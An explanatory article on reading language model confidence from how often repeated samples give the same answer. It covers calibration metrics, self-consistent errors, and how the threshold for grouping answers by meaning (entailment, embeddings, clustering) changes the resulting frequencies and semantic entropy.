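# Sampling frequency as a confidence score for language model answers, and the effect of the semantic-equivalence threshold

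## What does it mean to read confidence off repeated samples?

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question several times. An answer's *sampling frequency* is the share of responses that give it. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in nine responses out of ten, "Canberra" has a sampling frequency of 0.9, which a user can treat as a confidence score for that answer. The calculation uses only the text of the responses, so it works on commercial models whose internal probabilities the user cannot see.

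### Drawing answers from a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A random draw from those probabilities fixes the next token, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is therefore a product:

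p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

The model and the question together define a probability distribution over every string the model could write, and each response is one sample from it.

A setting called temperature changes that distribution. The software divides every logit by a constant T before applying the softmax. As Davis explains in *Confident AI* (2022), a T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Three candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1 have 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. When T is near zero, the most likely token is chosen every time, so the responses are all the same. Lowering the temperature can therefore push the top answer's frequency towards 1 without adding to what the model has learned about Australia. A sampling frequency describes a model at one temperature,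 which users cannot always choose. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, written for customers who use the model through its gateway, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

### Counting strings and counting meanings

If n_a of M responses give the answer *a*, its sampling frequency is f(a) = n_a / M. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times:

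| Response | Count |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 4 |
| "Canberra" | 3 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 2 |
| "Canberra, ACT" | 1 |

The most common exact string is "Sydney", with a frequency of 0.4. When responses are grouped by meaning, the most common answer is Canberra, with six responses and a frequency of 0.6. Grouping therefore raises the *top frequency*, the frequency of the largest group of equivalent answers, and changes the top answer from a wrong one to the right one. The result depends on which wordings are treated as equivalent. A stricter rule that separated "Canberra, ACT" from the other Canberra responses would give a top frequency of 0.5.

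The model's internal probabilities also belong to strings rather than meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so the probability that it names Paris is 0.9. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nobody can compute that sum in full, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Length also lowers a string's probability, so a model that favours full sentences gives each one a small probability even when they all name the same city.

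Sampling avoids the need to sum probabilities over every wording of an answer, since a response counts towards its group however it is worded. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) states that the frequency of an answer among independent responses is an unbiased and consistent estimator of the answer's probability under the model, meaning that it is right on average and converges to the true value as responses accumulate. This holds for an answer chosen in advance. Picking the largest group after looking at the counts biases the estimate, which matters most when M is small.

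### From voting to confidence

Repeated sampling came into common use as a way to choose answers. Models had been found to solve more word problems when prompted to write out their reasoning first, and the usual practice was to generate one response by taking the likeliest token at each step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They called this procedure self-consistency, and hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

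One paragraph late in that paper reports that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggests using this share as an "uncertainty estimate". Others soon used it that way. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an early test on GPT-3 in which self-consistency gave better-calibrated confidence on free-form questions than a supervised model of the older BERT type. By 2026 the method was routine enough to serve as a baseline. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about a network's internal activity, asks the same question twenty times and reports the share of samples that give the most common answer word.

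A vote over repeated samples succeeds if the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears in only 35% of the samples. To use that percentage as a confidence score, it has to match the probability that the answer is correct. Good results for self-consistency as a vote are therefore only weak evidence that frequency works as a confidence score.

Voting worked on problems with answers that a program could extract and compare, such as numbers or option letters. Wang, Wei and colleagues noted that open-ended text would need a measure of whether two answers agree. Grouping answers by meaning provides one.

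### Token probabilities and stated confidence

One of the two main alternatives to sampling is to read confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Many interfaces don't return these probabilities, and *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2025) gives that as the reason for trying sampling. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, the available parameters vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 did return some log probabilities.

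Access to token probabilities would not be enough to measure the confidence of a model that reasons before it answers. The probability of its final token depends on the chain of reasoning just written, and a different chain might have led to a different answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a measurement by Bahuguna on hard science questions. Samples that disagreed with the majority still produced their answers at a median margin of 20.52 nats, a probability ratio of roughly 800 million to one, and their margins were as large as those of the samples that agreed. One has to sample the reasoning again to find out that the answer varies.

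When a question can be answered in a single token, token probabilities can work better than counting repeated answers. Pauk and Pacheco had models label the moral framing of politicians' tweets. Scores based on the probability of the word "True" gave an F1 (a measure of labelling accuracy) of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for sampling.

The other alternative is stated or "verbalized" confidence, where the prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100. This takes little compute and doesn't require grouping answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that models tuned on human feedback could state confidences more reliable than their output probabilities. However, the stated number is itself generated text, and it is often too high. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and several scored worse on stated confidence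 than a random guesser would have by reporting its true chance of being right.

Direct comparisons have not clearly shown which of the three confidence measures is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested them with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Frequency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and the probability of "True" at 0.19, but with so few questions, the margins of error are much larger than the differences.

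### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary of how far a score falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts N questions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of questions n_b in its bin:

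ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Take 100 questions that fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12. The formula ignores the sign of each bin's error, so the ECE doesn't show that this imaginary model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the last. The gap between average confidence (0.69) and overall accuracy (0.61) is smaller, at 0.08, because the opposite errors partly cancel.

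Users also want right answers to score higher than wrong ones, which calibration does not measure. The common measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

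A score can have either property, ranking or calibration, without the other. Imagine ten questions with 20 samples each. The model gets five right, each with a top frequency of 0.95, and five wrong, each with a top frequency of 0.80. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a user who accepted only answers above 0.9 would accept no wrong ones. But the wrong answers still score 0.80, so the ECE is 0.425. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for all ten questions would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for deciding which answers to check. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly calls for both properties. Real models can show a milder version of the first example. In a small test by Ding, with 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each, the top frequency of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rank correlation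 of 0.74 with correctness, the highest of any model in the study, but an ECE of 0.24.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If the ranking is good, we can use enough questions with known answers to learn that a score of 0.80 means "probably wrong", and relabel the scale accordingly. Relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order can't fix a bad ranking.

### Agreement and correctness

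Sampling frequency estimates how often a model gives an answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* states that the frequency can stand in for the probability of being correct when the distribution of answers reflects the model's uncertainty over the correct answer. The inference depends on this condition, which more sampling cannot test. A model that has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" a thousand times out of a thousand. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that their own score can equal 1 for a model that is wrong on every sample. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 had an average top frequency of 0.835 and an accuracy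 of 0.482.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* when the model's default answer and all 15 samples are wrong and mean the same thing. They counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, which are now well behind the frontier. As the models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The paper also tested semantic entropy, a measure of how widely responses spread over different meanings. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but from self-consistent errors with only 0.46. The second figure follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error already has the highest possible agreement and a correct answer can at best tie with it. The trend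 with model size is more worrying, because it suggests that larger models mainly make fewer of the errors that sampling can catch.

Samples can also agree because of the form of the question. Ding reshuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content across the orderings for only 35% of them, so part of the model's apparent confidence in its answers was a preference for certain option letters.

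A second model helps somewhat, because it may not share the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But in Ding's results, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. Ding's questions were multiple-choice, with three wrong options each, and were selected for difficulty, so each result may hold for the kind of questions it was based on.

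Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers agree more often, using Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use identical weights, so any difference between them comes from the reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For example, if four of five wrong samples give one answer and the fifth gives another, a random pair has a 0.6 chance of matching. Switching reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), in one case from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition mathematics problems. It also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 0.37 to 0.14 on average. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are harder to tell from right ones by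 counting how many samples agree.

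## When do two answers count as the same answer?

A program that counts answers by meaning needs a test for whether two answers match and a procedure for sorting the samples into *answer groups* based on the results. The program treats all samples in a group as having the same meaning. Researchers use several tests and procedures, which can give different frequencies for the same samples.

### Comparing the wording

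The simplest test is a normalized string match. The program lowercases both answers, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", removes extra spaces, and checks whether the results are identical. "The Beatles" then matches "beatles". But the three wordings of Canberra in the earlier example become "canberra", "capital is canberra" and "canberra act", which still don't match. Normalization can also create false matches. For example, "1.5" matches "15" once the decimal point is deleted.

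Exact matching is a similarity test at its strictest setting. A looser test accepts two strings that share enough words. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then takes the harmonic mean of the shares of each text that it makes up. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" have one word in common, which is all of the first answer and a quarter of the second, so they score 0.4. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" have three of four words in common, so they score 0.75. Any cutoff that accepts the first pair therefore also accepts the second, even though its answers conflict. Word overlap is safer when responses are short and contain little besides the answer itself.

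Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L as their *matching rule*, the test for whether a model's answer agrees with the reference answer. They tried several cutoffs on the answers that OPT-30B, a 2022 Meta model, gave to questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model's accuracy was 50.6% with a cutoff of 0.3, 45.6% with 0.5, and 39.4% with exact matching. When the researchers marked 200 answers by hand, they agreed with the 0.3 cutoff on 96% of them, so exact matching must have rejected many correct answers.

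### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the first can't be true without the second being true too. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. They test this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that reads two texts and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Theirs is a version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the ones that generate the answers. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answers are "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The test then has four steps:

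1. The program puts the question in front of each answer. "Paris" alone makes no claim, so without the question it would entail nothing.
2. It joins the two texts with a separator, and the classifier labels the relation of the first to the second.
3. It swaps the texts and runs the classifier again.
4. It counts the answers as a match only if the label was "entailment" both times.

There is no threshold to set here, but requiring entailment to be the most likely label is itself a fixed decision rule. With three labels, entailment can meet that requirement with a probability of 0.34 if the other two have 0.33 each, and can fail it with 0.49 if "neutral" has 0.51. A researcher who required a probability of 0.9 in both directions would get more, smaller groups from the same classifier.

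The two-way rule treats two answers as different when one adds detail that the other lacks. Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, give the example of a model that answers "Paris" once and, another time, adds that Paris is iconic, romantic and more than 2,000 years old. The long answer entails the short one, but the short one does not entail the long one, so the rule separates them even though they agree on the capital of France. They instead use the higher of the two entailment probabilities as the pair's similarity, so entailment in one direction is enough.

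In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) similarly loosened the rule for one experiment because DeBERTa missed more equivalent pairs than larger models did. They accepted a pair if at least one answer entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how close two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them:

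cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors with the same direction have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0. Two answers match if their cosine is at least τ, the *grouping threshold*, so a higher τ makes matching stricter. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) groups 50 answers per question using a τ of 0.7 and the open embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2.

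This test makes the threshold explicit and takes little compute, because the embedding model processes each answer once and the comparisons are simple arithmetic. But the same τ, such as 0.7, can be strict with one embedding model and loose with another, because models differ in how they spread texts out. Its strictness also depends on the style of the answers, since full sentences that repeat the words of the question tend to resemble each other even when they name different cities.

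### Asking a language model

A general-purpose language model can also judge whether answers match. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two sampled answers and asked whether the first semantically entails the second. The model had to reply with one of the three NLI labels, and a match again required entailment in both directions.

When a model judges whether two answers match, the threshold depends on the prompt and the judging model. A prompt that asks whether two answers "mean the same" sets a stricter standard than one that asks whether they agree on the main point, but neither standard is a number that a researcher could report or adjust. A new version of the judging model may shift the standard even if the prompt stays the same.

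Another method is to reduce each response to a short canonical answer and group the responses whose canonical answers match. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) does this with a strong language model. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris". Ten samples require ten calls to the model, whereas comparing all 45 pairs in both directions would require 90. The instruction about what to extract serves as the threshold. "July 1969" and "1969" are grouped together if the model is told to extract the year, but stay separate if it is told to extract the full date.

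### From matching pairs to groups

Sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. The tests do not guarantee this. Imagine that a model answers the question "When did people first land on the Moon?" ten times:

| Answer | Count |
|---|---|
| A: "July 1969" | 4 |
| B: "1969" | 2 |
| C: "November 1969" | 4 |

Answer A is "July 1969", B is "1969", and C is a conflicting date in 1969. Under the looser entailment rule of Farquhar and colleagues, A and C each match B because both dates fall in 1969, but they don't match each other because they contradict. No grouping is consistent with all three decisions, so the groups depend on the algorithm.

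The most common way to group samples is greedy assignment to a first member. The first sample starts a group. The program compares each later sample with the first member of every group, puts it in the earliest group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. Kuhn and colleagues use this method with entailment, and Azizi uses an equivalent one with embeddings. It saves time because the program doesn't need to compare every pair.

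Connected components are simpler to define. The program links every two samples that match, and samples connected by a chain of links form a group. Two answers that contradict each other therefore end up in the same group if a single other answer matches both.

Hierarchical clustering needs a numerical similarity for each pair of samples. It starts with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no two groups have a similarity of at least τ. This is equivalent to drawing the merges as a tree, with distance (1 minus similarity) as the height, and cutting the tree at a height of 1 − τ. The user also has to define the similarity of two groups. Complete linkage uses the lowest similarity between a member of one group and a member of the other, average linkage uses the mean, and single linkage uses the highest. Single linkage gives the same groups as connected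 components.

Suppose that the similarities are 0.82 for A and B, 0.80 for B and C, and 0.65 for A and C, and that τ is 0.75. The pattern of matches is then the same as before, and the algorithms give these results:

| Algorithm | Groups | Top frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, A sampled first | A and B; C | 0.6 |
| Greedy, C sampled first | B and C; A | 0.6 |
| Greedy, B sampled first | A, B and C | 1.0 |
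| Connected components | A, B and C | 1.0 |
| Hierarchical, complete linkage | A and B; C | 0.6 |

The greedy result depends entirely on which answer comes first. If the order is random, the largest group contains July in 40% of cases and November in another 40%. In the remaining 20%, all the answers fall into one group, so the model appears completely consistent. Connected components and complete linkage don't depend on the order in this example, but connected components gives a confidence of 1.0 and complete linkage gives 0.6.

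Embeddings allow even larger gaps within a group. At a τ of 0.7, each member can be up to about 46 degrees from the first member. Two members on opposite sides of the first can therefore have a cosine as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02 with each other, making them about as similar as two unrelated directions.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order of comparison, but report that this caused no noticeable problem, since most of the groupings they inspected were clear-cut. Kaur and colleagues did find bad groups when they applied the same method to Llama-2-13B. For the question "Did he answer her?", about a conversation in a story, the 20 samples included "Yes", "No", "He did, only not directly" and "He told her his latest story". The method put several answers with different meanings into the group for "Yes". Kaur and colleagues suspect that comparing each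 sample with only one member of a group makes such errors more likely, and their own algorithm averages a sample's similarity to every member.

Kaur and colleagues' algorithm has no τ, but its formula implies a threshold. A sample starts a new group if its average similarity to every existing group is below α / (α + K), where K is the number of existing groups and α is a constant they set to 0.5. The threshold is therefore 1/3 with one group, 1/5 with two and 1/7 with three. Joining a group becomes easier as the number of groups grows, which is odd for a test of meaning. They tried values of α from 0.2 to 0.7 and saw little change in performance.

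When equivalence isn't transitive, the frequencies for a question may not add up to a fixed total. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) note this problem in *Sample then Identify*, which presents TRON, a method that turns frequencies into sets of candidate answers with a guaranteed error rate. They normalize the frequencies to correct the total. In the Moon example, if an answer's frequency is the share of samples that match it, "July 1969" and "November 1969" get 0.6 each and "1969" gets 1.0, a total of 2.2. Dividing by 2.2 gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, which add up to 1 apart from rounding, but this doesn't settle which answers belong together. The top score goes to "1969", which the model gave only twice, and 0.45 is no longer the share of samples in any group.

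Extracting a canonical answer from each response avoids the problem, though it can still assign the wrong label. Each response gets exactly one label, and responses with the same label always go in the same group.

### Semantic entropy

The top frequency uses only the largest group. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, summarizes the frequencies of all the groups:

SE = −Σ_c f(c) × log f(c)

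Here f(c) is the frequency of group c, and the logarithm is natural. The entropy is 0 when all samples are in one group and reaches its maximum, log K, when they are spread evenly over K groups. In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the two wordings of Paris together lowers it to 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues computed the probability of each group from the model's token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a "discrete" version that uses the share of samples in each group, which is the sampling frequency, and found that it performed about as well. Discrete semantic entropy and top frequency are computed from the same counts, so a mistake in grouping affects both. In the Moon example, reordering the samples can lower the semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.

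Entropy also depends on how scattered the other answers are, so it can change while the top frequency stays the same. A question with group frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, while one with a group at 0.6 and four at 0.1 has an entropy of 1.23. But entropy isn't a probability and doesn't belong to any particular answer, so we can't check an entropy of 0.67 against an accuracy of 67%. Researchers therefore mostly test how well entropy ranks questions the model answers correctly against those it gets wrong.

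By that measure, grouping answers by meaning is worth the effort. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the entropy of ungrouped strings over 30 combinations of datasets and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models that are now several generations old. The average AUROC was 0.79 with grouping and 0.69 without. The number of groups also helps predict whether an answer is right. In tests by Kuhn and colleagues on TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 groups when OPT-30B was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where the number of groups had an AUROC of 0.66 and semantic entropy had 0.77.

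### Agreement with human judgment

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment classifier by labelling 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA by hand. The classifier's output matched their labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples. The answers came from a 13-billion-parameter OPT model and were mostly short.

An error rate of 7.3% per decision can still cause mistakes in many groups. Grouping ten samples that all mean the same thing requires nine correct comparisons with the first one. If the errors were independent, at least one of the nine would be wrong for about half of such questions. The real share is probably lower, because the same few wordings recur and the classifier makes the same decision about each one every time. However, a test sample with many near-identical answers would understate the classifier's error rate on difficult pairs.

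Agreement also depends on the quality of the answers. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many of the CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the classifier was right on only 61 of the 100 decisions the researchers checked. People would struggle to group such answers too. Raising the temperature to explore more possible answers can therefore make the frequencies less reliable.

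Farquhar and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's entailment decisions agreed well with those of human raters, which is one reason they chose it for sentence-length answers. There is less evidence on using embeddings to match answers. Azizi combined cosine similarity with several string tests to match answers to references, then had a language model recheck the pairs this rule rejected. The recheck could find missed matches, but it did not check all the accepted pairs, so some false matches may remain.

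### Hard cases

Whether "1969" and "July 1969" are the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know. They agree if the question was about the year, but if it was about the month, the first answer is incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and they list one sample that says "1998" and two that say "1 October 1998". The entailment test separated the year from the date, so the top frequency for these three samples is 0.67 instead of 1, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. They comment that the difference was probably irrelevant in this context. In another of their examples, the same method grouped "the industrial sector of construction" with "the heavy industrial sector", although the second is more specific, so a user can't assume that a test will treat added detail consistently.

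The grouping test and the matching rule can also give different results when answers differ in detail. To decide whether an answer was correct, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it meant the same as the reference "within the context of the question". With those instructions, GPT-4 might accept both "1998" and "1 October 1998", while the grouping test counts them as different answers. The model then gets a low confidence score for an answer it gave every time in one form or another.

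Place names raise the same question and also require knowledge of geography. If a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born, "Ulm, Germany" entails "Germany" from the words alone, but "Ulm" entails it only for a classifier that has learned where Ulm is. A classifier without that knowledge would separate "Ulm" from "Ulm, Germany", though a reader would treat them as the same answer. A looser rule that accepts entailment in one direction would join both "Ulm" and "Munich" to "Germany", which could put a right and a wrong city in one group.

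Lists are hard to compare because none of these tests gives partial credit. Suppose the user asks for the three Baltic states. If each answer is read as a claim about which countries are Baltic states, "Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania" entails "Estonia and Latvia", but not the reverse. The two-way rule counts these as different answers, but the one-way rule counts them as the same, so the incomplete answers raise the apparent confidence in the complete one. "Estonia, Latvia and Finland" includes a wrong country, but a loose embedding threshold may still group it with the right answer because they share most of their words.

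Embeddings handle negation especially poorly. "Adults over 50 should have the vaccine" and "Adults over 50 should not have the vaccine" have the same topic and almost the same words, so their vectors may be closer than those of two paraphrases. No τ can then separate the contradiction without also splitting the paraphrases. NLI models are better suited here because they have a label for contradiction. Small differences in names pose a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes gave the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. A plain string match, the crudest of the tests, separates these two.

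Some questions have several right answers that do not mean the same thing. Azizi gives the example of asking for the capital of South Africa, which has three, one for each branch of government. A model that named each capital a third of the time would always be right, but its top frequency would be only 0.33. Loosening the threshold until the three cities match would not help, because other cities would then match too. The user would have to make the question more specific.

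### Counting claims in long answers

Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing, even if they contain no errors, because each includes facts that the other omits. Under a strict equivalence test, each of M samples would form its own group, and the top frequency would be 1/M regardless of the model's confidence. For long answers, researchers therefore split the text into claims and measure how often each claim recurs across samples.

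*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses a score of this kind that Mohri and Hashimoto developed. A language model divides the original answer into claims, for instance that the shingles vaccine takes two doses. GPT-3.5 answers the same prompt five more times, and a language model checks each claim against each new answer. The claim gets 1 if the new answer supports it, 0 if the new answer doesn't mention it and −1 if the new answer contradicts it, and its score is the average of these five values. If three new answers support a claim and two don't mention it, the claim scores 3/5 = 0.6.

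The score is the number of resamples that support the claim minus the number that contradict it, divided by the total number of resamples. It equals the frequency of support only when no resample contradicts the claim. With three supporting and two contradicting resamples, the score is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, whereas the frequency of support is 0.6. The score is negative when more resamples contradict the claim than support it. If one resample supports the claim, one contradicts it and three omit it, the score is 0, the same as when all five omit it. A user would have to calibrate the score before reading it as a probability.

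Checking whether a resample supports a claim requires entailment in only one direction, which removes some of the difficulty with detail. The resample "July 1969" supports the claim "1969", but the resample "1969" doesn't establish the claim "July 1969". This asymmetry is appropriate because the aim is to check a particular claim, not to decide whether two texts are equivalent.

Omissions remain ambiguous. A response may leave out the number of doses because the model is uncertain of it, or because that response happened to cover side effects instead. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking about each claim directly. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They grouped these answers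 and the original claim by meaning, computed the semantic entropy for each question, and averaged it over the six questions.

Every resample now addresses the claim, but each claim requires 18 new answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that some of the generated questions missed the point of the claim, and they regard question generation as the main cause of mistakes in the procedure. They also set the entropy to its maximum if more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", because otherwise consistent refusals would have looked like certainty.

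## How many samples are needed, and how is the count biased?

Even with perfect grouping, sampling introduces error. If a model gives a particular answer to a question with probability p, the share of M independent samples with that answer is usually near p but rarely equal to it. The share for the largest group is also too high on average, because the same samples are used to pick the largest group and to estimate its probability.

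### Random error and ties

The standard error of a frequency, its typical distance from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / M)

If a model gives an answer with probability p = 0.7, the standard error of the answer's sampled frequency is about 0.145 with ten samples and 0.065 with 50. Ten samples contain the answer exactly seven times in only 27% of cases, and at most five times or at least nine times in 30% of cases. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculated in *API Is Enough* that getting within one percentage point of p with 95% confidence would take 9,604 samples in the worst case, p = 0.5. They considered this impractical and used frequency only to rank answers, which requires less precision.

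The formula assumes that the samples are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with logs from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had answered each of 500 competition math problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If samples from one session tended to succeed or fail together, the success rate on a problem would vary more between sessions than expected by chance. The estimated correlation ρ between samples from the same session was 0.0007. Correlation multiplies the variance of a frequency by 1 + (M − 1)ρ, which is 1.03 for M = 50 samples, so the formula is accurate enough. This holds for separate calls with the same prompt, but samples may not be independent if the model can see its earlier answers, because it may repeat them.

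Frequencies also come in steps of 1/M. With ten samples, an observed answer can only score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so many answers tie. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, ten samples split five to five about a quarter of the time, and the program has to pick the top answer arbitrarily. Answers to different questions can also tie, and a cutoff on frequency must keep or drop all the tied answers together. Su and colleagues broke ties by adding the entropy of the question's samples and each answer's similarity to the most frequent one as terms in the score. On TriviaQA, with 20 samples per question and a permitted error rate of 20%, this cut the average number of answers kept from nearly 6.5 to 4.27.

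### Answers that never appear

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that the answer is missing from all M samples is (1 − p)^M. For p = 0.05, this is about 0.60 with 10 samples and 0.08 with 50. A 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once requires 59 samples. If the missing answer is the correct one, no method that selects from the samples can choose it.

The share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once gives an estimate of the probability that the next sample will bring a new answer. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If ten samples fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, two of the ten have an answer that appeared only once, so the estimated probability is 0.2. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) also uses the number of answers that appeared exactly twice to estimate how quickly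 this probability will fall, which helps decide whether another sample is worth drawing.

With so few samples, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates two bounds on its error. On average, the estimate exceeds the true missing probability by at most 1/M for M samples, or 0.1 for ten. The bound for a single set of samples is much weaker. At 95% confidence, it is above 1 for ten samples, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1, and lowering it to 0.1 takes about 2,600 samples.

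Unseen answers make semantic entropy too low, because the formula has no terms for them. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculated that ten samples should miss at least one answer group on average if the model has more than four possible groups and their probabilities follow Zipf's law (the second is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on). They then corrected the entropy for the estimated number of missing groups. For five small open models on biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the ten-sample entropy from between 1.64 and 2.04 to between 0.69 and 0.83. The true entropy is unknown, so they measured these errors against an estimate from 100 samples that also used token probabilities.

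### Why the top frequency is too high

With a single sample, the top frequency is always 1, however unsure the model is. More samples reduce this bias but don't remove it.

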